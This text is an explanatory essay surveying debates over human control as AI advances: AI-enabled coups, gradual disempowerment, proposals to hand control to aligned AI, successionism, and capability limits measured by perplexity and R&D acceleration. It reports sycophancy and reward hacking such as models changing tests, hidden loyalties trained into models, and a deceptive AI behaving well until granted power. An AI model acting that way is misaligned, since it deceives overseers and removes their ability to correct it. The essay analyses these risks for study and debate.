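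Loyal AI could make it easier for such a group to form. A coup has always needed willing soldiers and officials, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match. In each case the AI might be perfectly aligned with its principal, which would make it dangerous to everyone else. The paper's proposed remedies include auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several separate bodies access to the best systems, and training AI to refuse to help with a coup.

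Power could also concentrate without a coup or any plotting, through the weaker incentives to look after people that Drago and Laine describe in *The Intelligence Curse*. For example, the owners of AI can let markets run and stop paying for schools. Laine treats a coup as the most sudden form of the same problem, while Davidson thinks coups work differently and would concentrate power more.

Drago and Laine also disagree with Greenblatt about the remedy. They want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful, because they don't expect institutional reforms to be stable without it. Greenblatt replies that companies already have huge incentives to make workers who use AI more productive, and that speeding this up might not extend the time people stay useful. He would rather give people good representatives while they still have something to bargain with.

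His readers doubted that this would be enough. One asked what happens if each citizen has a single older model while the government runs tens of thousands of newer ones, and expected the citizen's model to end up persuaded of whatever the government wanted. Another asked what an AI representative could do for a labourer whom robots had replaced and who would have nothing to offer in a negotiation. The second objection is more serious because better AI wouldn't solve the problem. Strategy-stealing preserves people's shares of resources, so someone who starts with a very small share would still have a very small share. Whether such people would have income from capital, and whether their property would be secure, are separate questions.

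Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. But these representatives can't make money as freely as people who work only for themselves, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated. It depends on the monkeys' side having a lasting disadvantage against its rivals.

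### Ten bargains in a row

Krueger describes one way people could lose control even if their AI systems are loyal and honest. An aligned AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that would let him beat his rivals, or just survive, but that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The owner accepts because a rival who takes the same offer might otherwise put him out of business. He might have good reasons to accept once, but if he accepts ten such offers, all truthfully described, and the risks are independent, the chance that his AI is still aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

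Greenblatt thinks aligning AI would put people at a competitive disadvantage once, not repeatedly. He imagines two AI companies, one that wants its people to stay in charge and one that doesn't care. Either might have a lead of up to three months, with every lead in that range equally likely. If alignment is solved, the careful company's AI can compete just as hard as its rival's while using a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive, so the company wins about half the time. If alignment isn't solved, the company might delay for a month to work on safety, with a 50% chance of success. It then needs a lead of more than a month, which it has a one in three chance of having, and the safety work also has to succeed. This one-time delay lowers its chance of winning with people in charge from one in two to one in six.

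Which of them is right depends largely on whether an aligned AI makes its successors easier to align, as Davidson expects. If the first of Krueger's ten successors has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance that all ten are aligned is about 81%, compared with 35% if the risk stayed at 10%. Nobody knows whether the risk would fall, or how quickly, since each successor would also be more capable and perhaps harder to check. Krueger expects thorough checking to remain very expensive even if the technical problem is solved. Companies that skip it and ship a system that merely seems aligned would then have an advantage with each successor.

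### How loyal AI systems are now

AI systems do not yet meet the standard this view requires. Researchers have documented two faults that would matter in an adviser. One is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees. The other is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by changing the tests meant to check its code.

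A sycophantic AI adviser might tell a council member who is proud of her yearly vote that the vote keeps her in charge. An adviser that had learned to game its targets might propose keeping two analysts on the payroll without giving them time to check any figures. Either could do this without wanting power. Faults like these are also harder to spot in advice about the long run, because it may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

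In 2025, Kulveit had the impression that nobody was seriously trying to align AI with individual users, as opposed to training it to follow a developer's general rules. The kind of AI representative Greenblatt wants would have to side with its user against the company that made it, at least sometimes.

Greenblatt doesn't expect the premise of his argument to hold by default. He doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave all of humanity without power. But he thinks misaligned AI is "pretty likely" to do so, so he works mainly on misalignment.

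## The view that control should be handed over on purpose

Greenblatt hopes loyal AI will let people keep the final say, while supporters of handover think people should give it to an AI they have good reason to trust. The essayist Scott Alexander defended this position in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026), and by late November investors, journalists and the head of an AI company were arguing about it in public.

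According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter post, Alexander distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AI should rule the Earth after humans, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. Critics sometimes treat supporters of handover as people who want AI to triumph over humanity. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

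An AI that rules has nobody above it to give instructions, so "aligned" has to mean more here than doing what a principal wants. The AI would need good values of its own, or a reliable sense of what people would want if they thought about it carefully.

### Five versions of a handover

Alexander's five versions are called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of these names refer to familiar political ideas. If each AI did what its name suggests, power would divide roughly like this:

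| Version | What the AI decides | What people keep | Whether people could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | When elected leaders have broken the basic rules, and whether to remove them | Ordinary government the rest of the time | Only if the AI accepts its own removal as within the rules |
| President Claude | What a head of government decides, such as appointments and responses to crises | Elections, a legislature and courts | Yes, while people can still run a government without it |
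| Parliament of Angels | Laws, by a vote among several AI systems | Perhaps the choice of members | Yes, if people choose the members |
| Night Watchman | How to prevent violence, theft and fraud | Nearly everything else | Probably not, because the AI controls the use of force |
| God | Anything it wants to | Whatever it leaves to them | Only if the AI lets them |

Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and Turkey's army later treated itself as the guardian of his principles. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time returned power to civilians within a few years. A Kemalist AI would presumably also let people govern themselves until they went badly wrong, but it would decide what counted as badly wrong. Elected Turkish governments eventually curbed the army, partly because governments could retire generals and courts could try them. It is unclear how anyone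 could remove or try an AI that controlled the weapons.

An AI president would make far more decisions than a Kemalist guardian, but voters might be able to dismiss it. Whether they could in practice would depend on the same things as in the city that stopped writing its budget. After twenty years without human ministers, voters might find nobody able to take over.

A parliament of AI systems offers some protection against a hidden flaw in one of them. If five systems each had an independent 10% chance of having bad values, the chance that most of them did would be under 1%. But if all five were trained by the same method and shared its flaws, that chance could be close to 10%.

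"Night watchman" is a term in political philosophy for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. Under a night-watchman AI, the city council could go back to writing its own budget, and people would have a lot of everyday freedom. But they might have less chance of ending the arrangement than under an AI president, which would interfere in their lives much more. So the number of decisions an AI makes is a poor guide to how hard it would be to remove.

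Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last version. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This version is attractive partly because such an AI could set up any of the other four if it judged that people would be better off that way. But nothing would protect people if they had been wrong about its values.

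### The case for handing over

The simplest argument is that a superintelligent AI would govern better. People let surgeons and pilots make decisions that they couldn't make well themselves, usually without resentment. An AI that could predict a famine or a financial crash years ahead, and had no family interests to serve, might do more good than any elected government.

In *Rule by AI*, a series of blog posts interviewing Claude about how it might govern, Koenfucius (2026) likewise assumes that people would hand over government only if they expected AI to do the job better. But it is hard to say what the job is, because the residents of a city disagree about whether they want houses or roads, whereas a surgeon's patient wants to get well. An AI could work out the cheapest way to build either and still be unable to settle which they should have. In the second post, Koenfucius argues that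 an AI ruler's mission can't be to make everyone happy, though that may look like a safe choice.

Handover might also end tyranny and war. If an AI that belonged to nobody held power, there would be no position of power for a dictator with loyal AI to seize. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander argued that competition drives people to sacrifice whatever they value, and hoped for a superintelligence with human values that could stop this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a related argument that some future technology might make mass destruction so easy that civilisation could survive only with much stronger policing and global governance. His argument doesn't require AI to do the governing, but an AI could in principle provide both the policing and the governance.

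To illustrate this argument with made-up numbers, suppose that people who govern themselves face a 0.5% risk each year of a disaster from which they never recover. Over 200 years, the risk comes to about 63%. Someone who believed this might accept a 20% chance that a ruling AI would turn out badly, if a good one would prevent all such disasters.

By the same numbers, if ten more years of research would cut the risk from the AI to 10%, waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 86%, even after allowing for the risks of another decade of human government. People might also become wiser in the meantime and make better choices about whether to hand over control, though AI is improving much faster than people are. A committed supporter of handover could therefore want a long delay first.

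Other people accept handover mainly because they think humans will lose control anyway. If competition gradually takes decisions away from people, or a few people use loyal AI to rule everyone else, most of humanity will have no say in the terms. A deliberate handover would at least let people choose which AI takes over and under what conditions. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" has written that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations end up bringing it about faster and handing over more of themselves, whatever they set out to do.

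Mowshowitz, who quotes that remark, opposes handover but agrees with much of the diagnosis. He thinks the alternatives people suggest are either worse or too unstable to last. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become dangerous to the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. Mowshowitz points out that Barak's approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

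I think the instability argument is weaker than it looks, because a handover could be unstable too.

If the United States gave control to one AI and China to another, the two systems might compete much as the two countries had. To end the competition, the great powers would have to agree on a single AI, or on terms between several. Governments that could do that might also be able to agree not to build superintelligence. A defender of the handover could answer that governments would have to agree to it only once, whereas they would have to uphold a ban indefinitely. That is an advantage, but only because nobody could reverse the handover, which would also make any mistake so serious.

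### AI 2040

AI Futures' *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slower route to superintelligence, which its authors call Plan A. They are Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and three colleagues. They think that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that nobody has an adequate plan for controlling it. Plan A would work roughly as follows:

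1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence.
2. All AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what companies are doing and enforce limits on it.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They then make their systems more capable slowly and at about the same pace.
4. Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear deterrence, a country that tried to break away would risk losing the computing power it needed to do so.
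5. The world holds off superintelligence until 2040.

The authors recommend this plan and try to predict what would happen if governments adopted it, but they don't predict that governments will. They ask critics to compare it with the best existing plans, not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices.

Much of the plan is about who would be in charge when superintelligence arrived. The authors expect that if the race continues, people will lose effective control of their AI. Even if companies aligned it, a tiny group, possibly one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AI would then offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. If dozens of companies were equally advanced and published their research, no single group should have that opportunity.

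Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover so far. If control passes to AI at the end of such a process, people would have had more than a decade to study the systems first, and no single company would own the result. Those conditions are much better than a race would provide, but they would not make the transfer reversible. A threat to destroy data centres can restrain AI only while people can carry it out and could live without what the data centres provide. After a full handover, the AI would presumably control both the data centres and the weapons aimed at them.

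### Consent and proof of benevolence

Teslo doesn't see how most of humanity would consent, or what democracy would mean once people no longer decided where their civilisation was going. A city can amend its charter by a vote, but humanity has no comparable procedure. In practice, the choice might fall to whichever companies or governments had the AI, so it matters who "we" are when Alexander imagines that "we" have satisfied ourselves that an AI is fully aligned.

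Part of a handover could also happen inside a company without any public decision. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has warned about handover at AI companies. Apollo wants governments to get regular reports on how much of the relevant work the companies have automated.

Some evidence suggests that most people would refuse to hand over control. Koenfucius mentions a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a blissful life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. If the question used the word "pets", that alone probably put some people off. The poll is also weak evidence of how people would feel about a "night watchman" AI that left them to run their own lives.

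Defenders of handover could reply that nobody consented either to the present order, in which a few companies are racing to build superintelligence and a few governments could start a nuclear war. They could also propose a worldwide referendum, but the voters would be deciding for people not yet born, who might never get a vote on taking control back. The problem is milder with ordinary constitutions, because later generations can amend them or, if necessary, rebel.

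Teslo also asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. People can test an AI only while they still have power over it, and an AI with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well until they gave that power up. Suppose people start out 90% confident that an AI is benevolent, and it passes their test. If a bad AI would fail half the time, their confidence should rise to about 95%, but if a bad AI would always pass, it should stay at 90%. Examining the AI's internal workings could help, but the examiners would have to understand something much more capable than themselves.

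Alexander would hand over control only to an AI that people had found to be fully aligned. Teslo could accept that such an AI would rule well and still oppose any handover that people could actually carry out. On this point they disagree more about how sure people could ever be that they had such an AI than about what it would do.

A defender might add that a benevolent AI would know how much people value governing themselves and would leave them plenty to decide. Life could be pleasant under such an AI, but it could also withdraw the freedoms it granted, so people would have many choices without effective control. A right to leave would help. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both cited as a picture of a good future with AI, benevolent "Minds" run a rich civilisation in which people live well. Groups that dislike its direction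 can break away, and some do. People who could leave would not be fully absorbed, as long as they had somewhere to go that the same AI didn't run.

Even a benevolent and reversible arrangement would not answer one of Teslo's worries. She has found hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once AI did all the work. Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes feeling the same way about Alexander's godlike AI as about much smaller things, such as a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written and a friend's world record in a Pokémon speedrun. The friend had never run the game and got the record by prompting Claude for a couple of days. The record was real, and nobody lost political power. This kind of objection applies to AI that does things well, so better alignment would not answer it.

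### The view that AI should replace humanity

Successionists think the end of human rule, or even of humanity, could be a good outcome. Teslo's main example is Ginevra Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which presents creating our successors as a possible purpose of the human species. Davis calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Musk has used the same word, and thinks humanity would have done very well as a "biological bootloader" if superintelligence went on to reach the stars. Teslo says Musk's interest in AI began as a way to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Parekh, Musk feared in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors, but he now accepts that outcome.

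One philosophical argument for this view is that if happiness or knowledge is valuable, it should be just as valuable in a machine as in a brain, and future machines might have far more of it than people ever could. Preferring human beings just because they are human would be a kind of prejudice. The argument assumes that machines can have experiences that matter, which nobody has established. Even if they can, it doesn't follow that people have to disappear to make room for them.

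Some successionists argue instead that no values are objectively better than others, so an AI that took over the universe would have done nothing wrong. But the same premise implies that people would do nothing wrong by stopping it.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit looks at why such ideas might spread. Progress in AI and its risks are painful to think about, particularly for people helping to build it. An ideology that makes humanity's replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that discomfort, so he expects versions of it to catch on. Successionism could still be true, but the comfort it offers is a reason to be careful about treating its popularity among AI researchers as evidence for it. The same caution seems to apply to the belief that handover is inevitable.

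Handoverists and successionists can recommend the same transfer of power, but a handoverist would regard human extinction as proof that the transfer had failed, while a successionist might not.

### Who supports handover

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. She had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the essay, and Parekh reports that Teslo had spent that time talking to people in and around the companies. The estimate is an informed impression, and the people who talk to a newly arrived writer may not be typical.

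It is also unclear whom the figure counts. Parekh says the people Teslo describes range from those who welcome a benevolent superintelligence to those resigned to one. If the resigned AI developer she quotes counts as a handoverist, the 30 to 40 per cent includes people who would rather handover didn't happen. Williams cites the same estimate as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim. He also considers the view mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence on AI safety and on Anthropic in particular, but extremely unpopular with the public.

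Teslo has since said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These people might well support a slowdown if they thought one could work, so a count of handoverists may include some who hold that view only because they are pessimistic about the alternatives.

### Amodei's denial

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against the view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz thought this description uncharitable, because anyone who lets Claude write code has already given it some decisions to make. Such delegation is quite different from giving AI the final say over humanity's future.

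Amodei publicly rejected the idea that he or Anthropic supports handover. Mowshowitz found this consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. Despain Zhou mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide, apparently the same one, that envisioned a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed handover.

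Williams does not believe the denial. In his post of 5 December, he argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" contains a passage that invites this reading. Among several possible future economies, he mentions one in which AI systems run a capitalist economy and give people resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

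This evidence doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. He offered the AI-run economy as one possibility among several, and Brown could expect a handoff without wanting one. But Williams is right that someone can honestly reject handover as a goal and still describe a future in which AI decides what people get. Mowshowitz mostly accepts the denial. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know how unwelcome handover is but have nothing better to propose. He says they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AI systems will work out the rest later.

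## The view that people keep control only by holding AI back

Supporters of handover want an AI that people can trust with the final say. On the fourth view, people should avoid building an AI so far ahead of them that they have no choice but to trust it. Their control depends on how much more capable AI is than they are, so they have to limit that gap, or at least how fast it grows. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for such limits within hours of each other.

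### Why the size of the gap matters

People can check advice they couldn't have come up with themselves, either by following the reasons for it or by testing its results. If the council member's loyal AI adviser tells her that merging two bus depots will save $3 million, she can ask where the savings would come from, and a year later she can look at the accounts.

Both checks get harder as the adviser becomes more capable. Suppose it recommends a forty-year plan for the city's debt, based on patterns in other cities' finances that no economist has described. It can explain the plan in words she understands, but the explanation will be simplified, and she can't tell whether it leaves out something important. The results won't be known for forty years. She can still vote against the plan, but she has no better reason to reject it than to approve it.

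This is a problem even if the adviser's goals match hers exactly. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An aligned AI can misunderstand the person it serves, and she can correct it only if she notices. Those who rely on loyal AI also assume that people can tell a loyal adviser from one that only seems loyal, which gets harder as the gap between person and adviser grows.

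But people can sometimes check an AI's work even when the gap is large. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody has a test like that for whether a city should borrow more, so the case for limiting the gap is strongest where people can neither follow the reasons nor test the results quickly, which probably includes many of the decisions that set a society's direction.

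How fast the gap grows also matters. If regulators need 18 months to work out how to test a new kind of AI system, their tests will always be 18 months out of date. If AI then starts to improve twice as fast and regulators still need 18 months, the tests will lag by what used to be three years of progress. Slower development would reduce that lag without limiting how capable AI eventually becomes.

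Supporters of limits can also argue that a limit set too low is easier to correct than one set too high, because people can raise a limit later but may no longer be able to lower it.

In a TIME essay, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Will Marshall (2026) describes what is at stake as sovereignty and warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines. Sovereignty here has to mean effective control, not only formal authority. Feedbagel's *Will Marshall warns humanity is unprepared for the coming AI intelligence explosion* summarises another of his essays, which argues that people must find a way to control AI and then learn to live alongside it. Following that order takes time, which people will have only if AI doesn't advance faster than their means of controlling it.

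### What the proposals would limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published a year earlier, was less definite. It raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself, but only as a decision that safety research could inform.

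To work, the proposal would need a measure of capability, some idea of where people's ability to check AI runs out, and somebody to judge the safeguards. In a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but the limit would still be real, even though it could rise, if an outside body decided and sometimes said no.

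Amodei would rather limit the speed of AI development, and he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and in-house evaluators at the leading AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment.

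Suppose a company needs 240 days to build its next model with help from an older one, but only 120 days with help from its newest. If it has to wait before using the newest model, it can carry on with the older one at half the speed, so the wait delays the next model by half the waiting time. A 14-day wait turns 120 days into 127, and a 90-day wait turns 120 into 165.

The wait would matter much more if AI research became extremely fast. If each model could build the next in a week, a 90-day wait would still limit this to about four rounds a year. But the rule covers only "much stronger" models, so a company might get round it by making many models, each slightly stronger than the last. The law would need to define "much stronger", which would require a way to measure capability.

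In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more modest request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would presumably have to let governments see who is training what and confirm that the others have slowed down. Governments would find this request easier to accept than a limit, because it commits them only to being able to slow down.

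The last option is to refuse to build superintelligence. Nobody would then have to decide at each threshold whether safeguards were good enough for the next step. But governments would have to define superintelligence and stop everyone capable of building it from doing so for as long as the ban lasted. *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence only until 2040, after which people would again have to decide who was in charge.

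### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting AI capability requires a way to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests using perplexity, which AI researchers already measure. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Altman and Brockman refer to the same measure in their proposal. Developers begin by training a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the resulting model is, on average, about what comes next in text it has not seen.

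In a three-word text, one model gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that, taken because there are three words, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this number, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives each word a probability of 1/2 and has a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

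Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Predicting a text well is equivalent to compressing it. The first model could store the three words in six bits and the second in three. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, so progress in compression is a sign of progress in general.

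The measure also has some practical advantages. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has stayed useful while many AI benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who considers it much better than measuring computing power. Companies are learning to do more with the same computing power, so a cap on computing power would miss part of their progress.

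Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One problem with loss as a measure is that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Yet in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many benchmarks into one index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 about 152. GPT-3.5 scores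 about 119, so the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which loss mostly didn't capture, was more than three times the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. Models process text in pieces that may be longer or shorter than a word, and the size of the pieces affects the score. If a model gives the three-word text the same overall probability of 1/64 but processes it as two pieces, its perplexity is 8 instead of 4, although it predicts the text equally well. A company could also make its model do badly on a test made of computer code by keeping most code out of pretraining, then teach it to program later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. A shared limit would need a shared test, and companies that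 saw the test in advance could train for it.

The third drawback is that companies that reach a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, such as reward hacking. The limit could therefore lead them to build models that have slightly less raw ability but are more likely to cheat. Lorica notes that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the time before the next threshold to find better training methods.

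These objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki suggested combining loss with other measurements. The problem also affects measures other than perplexity. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that governments were basing AI laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.

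OpenAI's plan would have a gap even if loss could be measured perfectly. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and no point on that scale marks where people can no longer check what the model does. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator could therefore hold every company to the agreed limit and still allow models that people can't check.

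### How fast the gap is growing

The most detailed outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

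In the 18 months the regulators need to develop a test, AI would make about two years' worth of progress at 1.3 times the earlier rate and four and a half years' worth at three times.

The earlier rate was already fast. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. When METR included models from all developers, it found a further acceleration of about 1.4 times. Multiplying the two gives 2.7 times the pace of 2022 to early 2024, but this figure is rough because the two groups analysed different data.

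OpenAI's loss figures also point to an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models for which OpenAI published losses on text from its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the change may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test used little text.

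The public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Even the published numbers can depend on who describes them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

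That difference could have decided whether a limit set at exactly 2 took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So companies that set their own limits may pass them before anyone outside can tell. This is a good reason to put outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes.

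### Whether limits would last

Mowshowitz thinks most alternatives to handover are worse or unstable, including the AI companies' own plan, which he describes as making small improvements to alignment and monitoring and hoping for the best. Suppose this works for a while, and people end up supervising AI systems that could run companies and governments better on their own. Whoever supervised their AI less would then have an advantage, so people would stay in control only if almost everyone kept turning that advantage down. His only exception is not building superintelligence.

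His argument also applies to OpenAI's evolving limits. If the limits keep rising, AI eventually becomes superintelligent anyway, and people again have to choose between trusting it and supervising something they don't understand. Limits that only postponed this choice could still be worth having, because people would then make it with better tools for examining AI and perhaps better institutions.

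A refusal to build superintelligence would be hard to sustain too. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion today would cost $25 million in a year and $625,000 in two. The estimate probably describes the cost of running models, and the cost of training them may fall more slowly. But if training costs fall at all, a ban that initially covers a few companies will eventually have to cover thousands. Mowshowitz says only that refusal is less bad than the other plans he knows of, which could be true even if it is very hard to sustain. Rivals would also have to agree on a ban and trust each other to keep it.

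### Who would gain, and what delay would cost

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so requiring them could make it harder for newcomers to catch up. The charge fits the waiting period before using a much stronger model less well, because that would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. Sacks could still be right about the other requirements, which could protect Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere.

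Delay would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Altman and Brockman say that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases, and they consider it imperative to keep building smarter systems. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent just one death in a hundred, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 preventable deaths. Those deaths would be as irreversible as any loss of control, so supporters of limits can't argue that too much caution is a mistake people can correct later.

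How much people would lose by holding AI back depends on what the limit stopped. A ban on building superintelligence would still let hospitals and drug companies use existing AI, and they could probably get much more out of it. In 2025 OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". Patients might therefore lose very little from a few months' wait between models. They could lose a great deal if a ban lasted decades, particularly if some diseases turned out to be curable only with AI whose reasoning no doctor could follow.

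## Whether people keep power when their work is not needed

Holding AI back would, among other things, keep people useful for longer. The four views differ first on how much that matters for control. Kulveit and colleagues believe that governments and firms serve people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Davidson and Greenblatt think at least some people could stop working altogether and still keep power through property, public office and loyal AI.

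Pensioners are a difficult case for Kulveit's argument that people lose power when their work is not needed. Employers don't need their work and armies don't want them, yet in many democracies politicians fear upsetting them more than almost any other group. They vote in large numbers, many own their homes, and younger voters expect to be old one day. But pensioners live among people who still work, and no country has ever consisted entirely of pensioners. The closest example is a state that gets its revenue from oil or minerals rather than from its people's work.

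### States that live on oil

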